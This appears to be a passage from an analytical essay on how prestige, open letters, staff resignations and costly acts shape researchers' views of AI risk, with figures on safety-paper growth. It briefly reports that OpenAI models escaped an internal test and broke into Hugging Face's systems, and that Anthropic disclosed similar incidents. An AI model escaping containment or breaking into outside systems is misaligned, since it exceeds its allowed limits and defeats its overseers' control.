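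Bengio went further on 8 October 2026, in a letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He urged those who truly put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He accepted that insiders had real reasons to stay, since they have information and resources that nobody else has. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes came second to releasing the next model. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks before, on the resignation and fatalism among the staff who remained.

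Bengio and LeCun both have interests at stake. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he mentions in his letter that it needs people. LeCun runs his own new AI company, AMI Labs, and calls the warnings terrible marketing for the industry.

The October letter is the most direct appeal to prestige in this history, because Bengio addressed the people who have most reason to respect him and asked them to make a large sacrifice. An investigator could therefore test its effect by comparing departures from frontier labs before and after the letter, among his former students and among similar colleagues who never worked with him. If the letter succeeded, however, it might weaken support for safety inside the labs. If 20% of a lab's staff were committed to some safety measure and half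 of them left, the other half would make up 11% of the remaining staff, below the 17% needed to tip a group with a conformity exponent of 2.

### What readers learn from a list of names

A signed statement gives readers cues about both prestige, from the famous names, and how many people agree, from the length of the list.

The Center for AI Safety hoped its *Statement on AI Risk* would end a case of pluralistic ignorance. The Center explained that it can be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement should "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who share that concern. Staff at Google and OpenAI used the same reasoning in a 2026 letter about military uses of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that officials could play the companies off against each other only "if none of us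 know where the others stand".

When language researchers predicted each other's views on the risk of catastrophe in 2022, their average guess was almost exactly right. The Center's list may therefore have had little misperception to correct in that part of the field, but it could still have changed what people felt able to say aloud.

Signature counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz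 passes on a count that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff on LinkedIn, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

Neither the count of 1,200 signatories nor their 4% share of the workforce reliably shows how widespread support was. The staff totals include people in sales and administration, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher. Those who didn't sign could be opponents, supporters who feared the consequences, or people who never heard about it.

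Nearly a quarter of the signatures were anonymous and so carried no prestige. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on 28 July, when 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous. They preferred not to give their names even though several of the most senior people in the industry had given theirs.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies' founders and chief scientists taking up a cause that once belonged to AI sceptics and academics. That is roughly what would happen if the laureates' warnings had gradually influenced the labs, but there are other explanations. The heads of three labs had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the change among leaders was partly tactical. OpenAI had also just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into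 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Nolan reports that the incident appeared to cause widespread alarm. Some staff may have signed because their employer did, which would be closer to dominance than to prestige. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording.

Organisers can also attract more signatories by weakening the text. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports "Pacing the Frontier", thinks its drafters said about as much as they could without losing signatures. They wrote of "pacing" instead of pausing, asked only for preparation, and avoided spelling out the worst risks. Earlier statements involved similar trade-offs. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the 2023 pause letter attracted top researchers such as Bengio and Russell but no leaders of AI companies except Elon Musk. Company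 leaders did sign the extinction statement, which mentioned a more frightening outcome but demanded no restrictions. Even LeCun agreed to the broad Asilomar Principles of 2017. More signatures in one year than in another are therefore poor evidence that opinion has changed.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read all of the letter.

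People signed the letter because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to prompt regulators or alert the public. Others wanted to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The signatories' worries ranged from misinformation and lost jobs to the concentration of power.

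These interviews provide little evidence about copying, because the Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of top researchers weeks before publication, when there was no public list of signatories to follow. The early signatories' names may have influenced later signatories, who numbered over 50,000 by late May, but nobody asked the later signatories whether they had.

The study does show that a list of signatories can mislead people about expert opinion, even when it is meant to correct a false impression. A student who saw hundreds of eminent names under a letter about losing control of civilisation could reasonably have concluded that the signatories feared this, when many of them feared something milder or something else.

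### When equally prestigious people disagree

The three laureates have very similar honours. They shared the Turing Award and, in 2025, another prize, which LeCun and Manyika mention in a published conversation. Suppose each laureate has a prestige of 100 in a field of 100 people, the other 97 each have a prestige of 1, and newcomers copy people in proportion to their prestige. The three laureates then receive 76% of all copying. Suppose also that 40% of the other 97 are worried about catastrophe.

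| Laureates who are worried | Chance that a newcomer becomes worried | Share worried in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 85% | 100% |
| Two | 60% | 67% |
| One | 35% | 33% |

LeCun's dissent lowers the chance from 85% to 60%, and it matters more over time. If the laureates never change their minds and copying continues, opinion among everyone else drifts towards the laureates' own split, so in this model one holdout with equal prestige is enough to prevent a consensus.

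The result depends on who counts as a leading figure. Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley, whom *Science* once described as the most influential computer scientist, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence was a "science-fiction term". He also said he saw no real concern about extinction among researchers, as opposed to young people at the companies. Adding him makes the split two against two, and then adding Russell makes it three against two. Advocates on either side can choose a list on which the most eminent people agree with them.

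Real newcomers have reasons for following one laureate over another. They may choose the one with more relevant expertise or the one they see most often. If they follow the one they see most often, students at Mila, the research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, should be more worried than those who trained in LeCun's group at Meta, even if the two sets of students started out alike. Newcomers may also follow whichever laureate already agrees with them. In that case, the laureates' disagreement changes nobody's mind and only gives each camp a respected researcher to cite.

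Hinton's prestige rose suddenly in October 2024, when he won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics. His opinions about AI risk and his arguments for them did not change. If worry about AI risk then grew more among researchers who respected him than among those who did not, prestige would be a good explanation, although the prize also brought him more press coverage. Surveys of the same researchers in September and November 2024 would have been unusually informative.

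### Safety papers before and after the warnings

Opinion surveys taken in 2022 and 2023 found no sign that the warnings had made established authors more concerned. Behaviour changed much more. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three main conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers | Share compared with year before |
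|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | × 2.1 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | × 0.9 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | × 1.4 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | × 1.6 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | × 2.7 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | × 1.5 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | × 1.4 |

Safety research was already speeding up before the famous warnings, which explain almost none of the growth in 2023. Researchers submit their papers months before a conference meets, and the last deadline for that year's three conferences fell in mid-May, about two weeks after Hinton left Google and two weeks before the extinction statement.

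The timing of the 2024 jump is consistent with either the warnings or the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 having caused it. If the share had kept growing at its 2023 rate, it would have reached 2.4% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2026, so something temporarily sped up growth, which then slowed to slightly below the earlier rate. A dramatic event would produce this kind of one-time increase, but several happened within six months of each other.

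The topics of the papers fit the chatbot explanation fairly well. About 40% of the safety papers concern alignment training, safeguards or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Any company that sells a chatbot needs these, whatever its view of extinction risk. The largest single topic, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside a model. Over the whole period there were only 34 papers on scheming and deception, nine on using a model safely even if it cannot be trusted, and three on biological risks. If Hinton and Bengio inspired most of the growth, it is surprising that so few papers address some of the dangers they talked about. But conferences are slow to accept new subjects, and a lot of safety research appears elsewhere.

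Cheap access to models is another possible cause. In 2023 Meta began releasing Llama models that researchers could download and examine internally, which made interpretability and red-teaming possible on a university budget. Because Meta employed LeCun, it would be surprising if these releases had increased the number of safety papers as much as Hinton and Bengio did, but the timing makes it possible.

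New funding from safety organisations seems less important, at least as a direct cause. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder that specialises in safety. By 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers the search could retrieve (16%) had one, though the search probably missed about a tenth of such affiliations. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of about 2,300 papers. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the specialist community. A Turing Award winner might have influenced these researchers, but so might ChatGPT, which they could use themselves.

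Bengio may have had some influence at his own institute, Mila, which led 46 of the safety papers, more than any other organisation except MATS, a fellowship programme that trains newcomers to safety research. But that count may also reflect Mila's size, as one of the largest academic centres for machine learning, and the classification, which was deliberately lenient in crediting institutions other than companies. A fair test would compare Mila's share of safety papers before and after Bengio changed his mind with the same figures for a similar institute whose founder did not.

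Part of the rise may reflect a change in how researchers describe their work. Because the language model was given only titles and abstracts, a researcher who had always studied the insides of neural networks would be counted once she started mentioning safety in her abstracts. Warnings from prestigious researchers could plausibly have encouraged such mentions. That would show that safety had become respectable, which matters for norms, but not that anyone was doing different work.

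### A broader count of safety research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, counts safety papers far more broadly and finds a much smaller change. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that safety papers grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, before any of the warnings, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports 312% growth between 2018 and 2023. Both figures amount to about 33% a year. ETO reports an especially big jump in 2023, but safety made up about 2% of all AI research in both counts because the rest of the field was growing too.

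ETO's broad safety category includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, which the conference count mostly puts in other categories. The narrower safety research that Hinton and Bengio were calling for could therefore have grown rapidly while the broad category only kept pace. ETO's two periods also share most of their years and end too early to capture much of researchers' response to the warnings.

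Of the other possible causes of the field's change, the rise of language models remains the hardest to dismiss. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the yearly number of papers about them grew 886% between 2019 and 2024. With that many more people studying language models, some would have studied their faults even without encouragement from leading researchers.

Hinton and Bengio both live in Canada, where they trained many of the country's AI researchers, so if their public positions influenced other researchers, Canadian safety research might have grown unusually fast. ETO's *AI safety* reports that safety research grew 137% in Canada between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% in the United States, 119% in Britain, 139% in Germany and 365% in China. This is a weak test, since fame crosses borders easily and some countries were expanding all their research, but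 it gives no sign that living near the laureates made much difference.

Applications to safety training programmes could show the effect on newcomers sooner than papers do, because a student can apply within weeks of hearing a speech. But applications can also rise for other reasons, such as a large grant that lets a programme offer more places, pay better stipends and advertise more widely. The most useful data would be the number of applicants each week around 1 May and 30 May 2023, along with their answers to a question about what prompted them to apply.

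### A public event at Harvard

Researchers have rarely measured opinions immediately before and after someone publicly argues that AI is dangerous. Kestin and Soares did so at a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, and the audience did the same for 13 minutes. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

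About half the audience worked outside academia, a quarter in scientific fields and a quarter in other fields, and another 15% were retired. Only 9% were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, so this was not an audience of AI researchers. On arrival, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent was around 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the Harvard version also assumed that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded.

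Afterwards the median was around 70%, and the mean had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

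This fits the theory that inexperienced people are the most ready to learn from others. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference wasn't simply that experts had less room to change theirs. But newcomers were also hearing many of the arguments for the first time, so content bias would produce the same pattern. The fall among experts also comes from two people.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the arguments, the speaker's standing, and sitting in a room full of worried people. Some respondents may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour on the subject, even anonymously. People rated their prior familiarity only after the event, which could have altered how much they thought they had known. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk. The results make it plausible that a persuasive event can shift people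 who are new to the question for at least a few minutes. Most AI researchers have been hearing about AI risk since 2023, so the most relevant result is probably the one for people who had already heard a great deal, whose average rose by three points.

### Crutzen and the taboo on geoengineering

In climate science, people often credit a single eminent scientist, Paul Crutzen, with opening up geoengineering, a subject his colleagues avoided. Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, for example by putting sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. SRM360, a website about such methods, describes the idea as very much on the fringes of climate research until 2006. That year Crutzen, who had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on ozone, published an essay in the journal *Climatic Change* proposing that scientists investigate it.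 He wrote that it would be best to cut emissions so far that nobody needed it.

Research did grow afterwards. Belter and Seidel (2013), in *A bibliometric analysis of climate engineering research*, describe a dramatic increase in publications over the previous five years. The increase therefore began in about 2008, two years after the essay. That delay is believable, since scientists first had to find money and run their models.

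The evidence for Crutzen's influence is in one respect better than the evidence for Hinton's or Bengio's, because 2006 had no equivalent of ChatGPT's release. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991, the clearest natural demonstration that sulfur in the stratosphere cools the planet, had happened fifteen years earlier without starting much research. Scientists already had the facts, but they may have needed someone of Crutzen's standing to make the research acceptable.

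Still, the case rests mainly on the order of events and on what people in the field remember. Emissions kept rising in those years, so more scientists may have started looking for a fallback even if no laureate had suggested one. Britain's Royal Society published an influential report on geoengineering in 2009, which could have caused some of the later growth or could itself have resulted from the essay. A stronger test would compare geoengineering with other unpopular climate proposals that no Nobel laureate had supported.

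Crutzen only had to convince people that a serious scientist could study geoengineering, not that it was a good idea. Hinton and Bengio may have influenced AI safety in the same way, which would explain how safety papers could multiply while opinions hardly changed. After May 2023, a PhD student who worried that colleagues would think she was a crackpot could point to two Turing Award winners. Many researchers could have been influenced this way, since 68% of the conference authors who answered the question in 2022 already wanted safety research to have higher priority, and it made up only 1% of papers that year.

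## Resignations and other costly acts

An eminent scientist risks very little by signing a public statement of concern, so a sceptical student may wonder how strongly the scientist holds that concern. Resigning from a well-paid job over it is harder to dismiss. Several researchers left frontier labs between 2024 and 2026 and said publicly that their employers were being reckless. Jacob Coxon drew by far the most attention, though he was 27 and almost unknown outside the labs. His case is hard to explain if people mainly copy the prestigious.

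### Why learners look for costly acts

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who had developed the theory of prestige with Gil-White, proposed in 2009 that people also look for what he called credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts that would be foolish if the speaker were insincere. Talking takes little effort, and people can gain by recommending things they don't believe, so a learner who accepted every confident claim would be easy to exploit. Henrich suggested that learners protect themselves by giving more weight to these acts than to words.

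If a guide says the ice on a lake will hold and then walks out on it, this is stronger evidence than her statement alone, even though the walk seems safe to her if she trusts the ice. A costly display is an act that would be a large sacrifice or risk for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses, but it may be a small one for someone who does. For example, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone by 2030 has little reason to value shares that she would sell in 2032, so giving them up is a small sacrifice for her.

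In Henrich's model, each person either holds a demanding belief or doesn't, and either performs a matching practice or doesn't. Learners meet people of all four types and tend to copy those who seem to be doing well. They give everyone less weight because anyone might be insincere, but they restore much of that weight to someone who both holds the belief and performs the practice, and less of it to someone who does neither. The practice's demands make it less attractive, though it appeals more to people who already hold the belief.

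Over a wide range of assumptions, the population can settle into a stable state where either everyone holds the belief and makes visible sacrifices for it, or no one does. The outcome depends on how common these sacrifices were at the start. Two labs with equally worried staff could therefore end up with different habits if, early on, senior people at only one of them had visibly held back a product for safety reasons.

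A short calculation shows how much an act can reveal. By Bayes' rule, which is not part of Henrich's model, the odds that a speaker is sincere become

odds after the act = odds before × s / i

where s is the chance that a sincere person would do it and i is the chance that an insincere person would. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a researcher's warnings are sincere or a form of marketing. If 30% of sincere people would sign an open letter and 20% of insincere people would too, a signature raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 60%. If 2% of sincere people would resign but only 0.1% of insincere people, a resignation raises it to 95%.

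However, a sincere belief can still be wrong. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job in 2022 after saying that the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient. Few AI researchers adopted his belief.

### Evidence from outside AI

In experiments around 1970, adults urged children to be either generous or selfish, and then gave away or kept their own winnings. The children's donations depended much more on what the adult did than on what the adult said.

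A 2018 study of home solar panels by Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues comes closer to the persuasion of educated adults. It examined a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns, where volunteer organisers encouraged their neighbours to install panels. Organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. Keen organisers might have been better recruiters anyway, but the team's online experiments supported the idea that installing panels made people more persuasive.

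Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler compared 83 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century, and found that religious communes lasted longer when they demanded more of their members, such as giving up alcohol or personal possessions. They found no such pattern among secular communes. AI labs are secular too, so costly commitments may do less to hold a safety culture together than the religious cases suggest.

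### What the people who left gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. He kept it because journalists revealed the terms in May and OpenAI dropped them. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Under Henrich's theory, though, the refusal still counts as a costly act because Kokotajlo was prepared to lose the equity when he made his decision.

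Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, the same week as Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Neither had to leave the industry. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, and Sutskever soon founded his own AI company.

Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reports that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team, warned that "the world is in peril".

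Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so he had helped build the systems he warned about. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested.

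| | Lab | Work | Known sacrifice | Views of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | Alignment | Senior post | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic | Safeguards | Job | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining | Job and unvested equity | 169 million in five days |

The first two view counts come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the third comes from *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so 169 million views means far fewer than 169 million people.

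Coxon's sacrifice is also hard to measure. He told Mills that he still owns equity in OpenAI, so he might have gained by embarrassing Anthropic. But he criticised both companies and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would probably have reduced the value of his shares. Accounts also differ on how long he worked at Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Someone who leaves after six weeks, or four months, has less to lose than someone who has ten years of friendships at work and leads a team.

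### Why Coxon's warning spread

Coxon's own prestige explains almost none of the attention the resignation drew. Lichtenberg points out that more senior and better-credentialed people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, was one of them. If attention depended on the standing of the person leaving, Sutskever and Leike should have drawn far more than Coxon did.

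The size of the sacrifice isn't a good explanation either. Kokotajlo risked most of what he owned, but most people who heard of him did so because of the scandal over OpenAI's exit terms. In September, Mills broke the story about the equity on the evening after the resignation, when the post already had over 115 million views, about two-thirds of its total by the end of that week. Readers knew from the first line that Coxon had quit his job, but everyone else in the table had quit too.

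Timing probably mattered more. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents. Garfinkle quotes her colleague Emily Forlini, who thinks the break-in gave the public a tangible example of AI going rogue, and that worries about jobs and data centres had made people readier to listen. Sharma had warned about the same company seven months earlier, before the break-in and Anthropic's disclosures.

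Coxon also had help with publicity. He gave media interviews on the day he posted. According to paddo, sceptics found that *The Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy had shared it within 15 minutes. Many people who speak out when they leave arrange press coverage in advance, and this does not make Coxon less sincere, but the publicity makes the view count a worse measure of how persuasive people found him.

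The blogger paddo thinks Coxon's thread spread mainly because his colleagues agreed with him, whereas earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan clearly on track to solve the alignment of superintelligence. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), published early the next morning, reported his reply and his view that the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, both safety researchers at Anthropic, also backed Coxon's account.

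The endorsements came early enough to have driven much of the attention. But the post was spreading very fast overnight anyway, and colleagues may have replied because so many people had already seen it. Sharma's case and Coxon's differ in timing, publicity, endorsement and bluntness, so comparing them can't show which mattered most. An experiment could separate such effects by showing everyone the same warning but telling some that the researcher had given up his shares, others that a senior colleague agreed, and others neither.

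### What the colleagues' statements added

Coxon's central claim, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, was that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. Hubinger and Marks work with the people concerned, so unlike a famous outsider, they could confirm this. Their replies were therefore corroboration from witnesses as well as endorsements from people with standing.

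Hubinger's number was in line with what researchers had said before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that when asked specifically about losing control of AI, the typical respondent in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Researchers had given such numbers on anonymous questionnaires for years, but it was new for an alignment lead to give one in public, under his own name, in support of someone who had just accused his employer of gambling with people's lives.

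Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal opinions they already held once others have gone first. This resembles Granovetter's thresholds, in that Coxon spoke without waiting for anyone, Hubinger and Marks needed only one person to go first, and others followed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was a time for extreme caution, and two members of OpenAI's safety staff said the labs should slow down. On 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

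By then, agreeing with Coxon was fairly safe for an Anthropic employee. It had been riskier on the first night, when the company was preparing to go public and nobody knew how management would react. The early replies are therefore better evidence of sincerity than the later ones.

There is no sign that any of these people changed their minds because of Coxon. By his account, Anthropic's staff already understood the risks well. The people who had underestimated the staff's worry were outsiders, so this was not pluralistic ignorance within Anthropic. The cascade changed the norms for what researchers would say publicly, and it may have affected students and other labs' staff more than Hubinger's own team.

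Marks also wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, prestige inside these companies encourages concern, because newcomers who copy senior colleagues will become more worried. The 2023 survey of conference authors found no such pattern, but the labs may well be different, because people who joined them early often did so out of concern about AI. Marks's claim is one employee's impression, and nobody has published a survey of lab staff by seniority.

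### Costly acts by companies

Companies can also make costly displays, and outsiders can judge them in the same way. Garfinkle reports that shortly after Coxon's resignation, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. The share sale might value the company at over $1 trillion, but Nolan had reported a few days before Altman's statement that OpenAI's timetable had already slipped towards the following year. If the sale was unlikely to happen in 2026 anyway, Altman gave up little by ruling it out.

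The pauses that followed the summer's break-outs are similarly mixed. Both companies suspended some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Nolan reports steps to pause training as well. These steps probably slowed them down. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. In Henrich's account, learners look at whether people's actions match their words, and an engineer at OpenAI could reasonably have been unsure which of these decisions to learn from.

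Amodei's agreement with Coxon is harder to interpret. The day before the CNN interview, he had published an essay calling for companies to pace AI development, in which, according to paddo, he ruled out halting model training. To paddo, a chief executive who accepts that his product could kill everyone and keeps building it has given up nothing. Anthropic's founders have always argued that dangerous AI is coming regardless and that a careful company should be among those building it. Somebody who sincerely believed this would keep building, as would somebody who only wanted the money, so s and i in the formula above are about equal and the decision to continue is hardly evidence either way.

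### The price of dissent

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

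Outsiders can't know who is right without seeing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. But the dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is correct. Cautious employees who can't tell whether the offence was mishandling information or annoying management will avoid both. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested shares and used to think that raising a concern with an outside evaluator carried a 1% risk of dismissal. If she now thinks the risk is 5%, the expected cost of speaking has risen from $20,000 to $100,000, though her opinion about safety hasn't changed.

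David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. In his resignation essay he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's opinion deserves some weight because someone who compiles such reports can see how the published procedures compare with what staff do. But it is one person's judgment of a large company, and he published it after deciding to leave.

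Penalties make dissent rarer but each dissenter more credible, because people with weak or selfish reasons are the first to give up. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 staff, 400 are seriously worried about safety, and some of the other 600 might join in public criticism out of a grudge or a wish for attention.

| Penalty for speaking out | Worried staff who speak | Others who speak | Share of critics who are sincere |
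|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60 | 77% |
| Moderate | 40 | 3 | 93% |
| Severe | 4 | 0 | 100% |

A listener should trust each of the 43 critics who speak under a moderate penalty more than each of the 260 who speak without one. The gain is small, though, because credibility can rise only from 77% to 100%, while the number of critics can fall almost to zero. The penalty also makes the critics easier to mistake for a fringe. If a newcomer assumed that the visible critics were the only worried staff, she would estimate the worried share at 26% without a penalty and 4% with a moderate one, when it is actually 40%. With a conformity exponent of 2, her chance of becoming worried herself would drop from 11% to 0.2%.

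Severe penalties could still backfire on a company if journalists give one dramatic resignation more coverage than forty ordinary complaints. The coverage would help outsiders learn about the problem, but the resignation would be a poor substitute for the complaints, which might have reached managers earlier and in more detail.

Risking a penalty makes dissent more credible only if the audience knows about the penalty. Until May 2024, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew that departing staff could lose their equity if they criticised the company. Outsiders who noticed that most of them said nothing might have concluded that they had no criticisms, and those who heard a critic would not have known that the critic might lose equity for speaking.

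### Who leaves and who stays

People who resign are not a random sample of their colleagues. If each year one in a thousand of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees quit over an extreme view, the public would see about five alarming resignations, even if everyone else was calm. Public statements by current staff reduce this problem a little, but staff who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to post, and some may have worried about looking callous.

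Leaving can also bring rewards. Kokotajlo went on to lead a group that publishes widely read forecasts about AI, and Coxon, who had been little known, was in the national news within a day. Neither could have counted on that beforehand. But the next person to resign knows what happened to Coxon and can expect interviews, followers and perhaps a book contract. Each celebrated resignation makes the next one slightly weaker evidence of sincerity, because more people would now resign for the attention.

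Coxon's position was also more moderate than his thread implied. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Someone who saw only the headline might have thought he was reporting misconduct. His resignation is good evidence that he expects disaster if the race continues, but weak evidence about how carefully Anthropic tests its models.

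Hubinger stayed, although he gives a frightening estimate and admits that his company has no adequate plan. He may believe that he can reduce the danger more from inside, which is the judgment that Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to reconsider in October. Staying can be as sincere as leaving, but outsiders find that sincerity much harder to judge, because a colleague who cares only about her salary would also stay. Researchers who share an office with someone who stays for sincere reasons may know the difference, having watched her turn down a promotion to a product team or hold up a release over a test result, but a student who follows the field through the news would never hear about it.

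## Movement of researchers between labs

Researchers who leave a frontier lab often join a competitor. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Jacob Coxon had made the same move before he quit Anthropic in 2026. Each move changes the mix of opinions at both companies, even if the researcher never mentions safety. The newcomer may also persuade new colleagues or gradually adopt their views. Models of migration between societies help separate these effects. Job records show fairly well who has moved where, but no published dataset records what researchers thought about safety before and after they moved.

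### Why random movement makes groups alike

Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, starts from a model that geneticists use. In each round, everybody has the same chance, m, of leaving their group. The leavers form a common pool and then fill the vacancies at random. If a share p of a group held some view before the round, and the average across all groups is p̄ (p-bar), the share afterwards is

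p′ = p(1 − m) + p̄m

The first term covers the people who stayed, and the second covers the newcomers, who hold the view at the average rate because they come from everywhere. Subtracting p̄ from both sides gives p′ − p̄ = (1 − m)(p − p̄), so each round removes a fraction m of the group's distance from the average. At m = 0.1, seven rounds remove more than half of that distance.

Suppose labs A and B each have 1,000 staff, and 30% of A's staff and 60% of B's are safety-minded. If 100 randomly chosen people from each lab change places, A loses 30 safety-minded people and gains 60, so its share rises to 33%, while B's falls to 57%. This corresponds to m = 0.2 in the equation, because half the people who enter a pool shared by two labs return to their original lab. After ten such swaps, the labs would be at about 43% and 47%.

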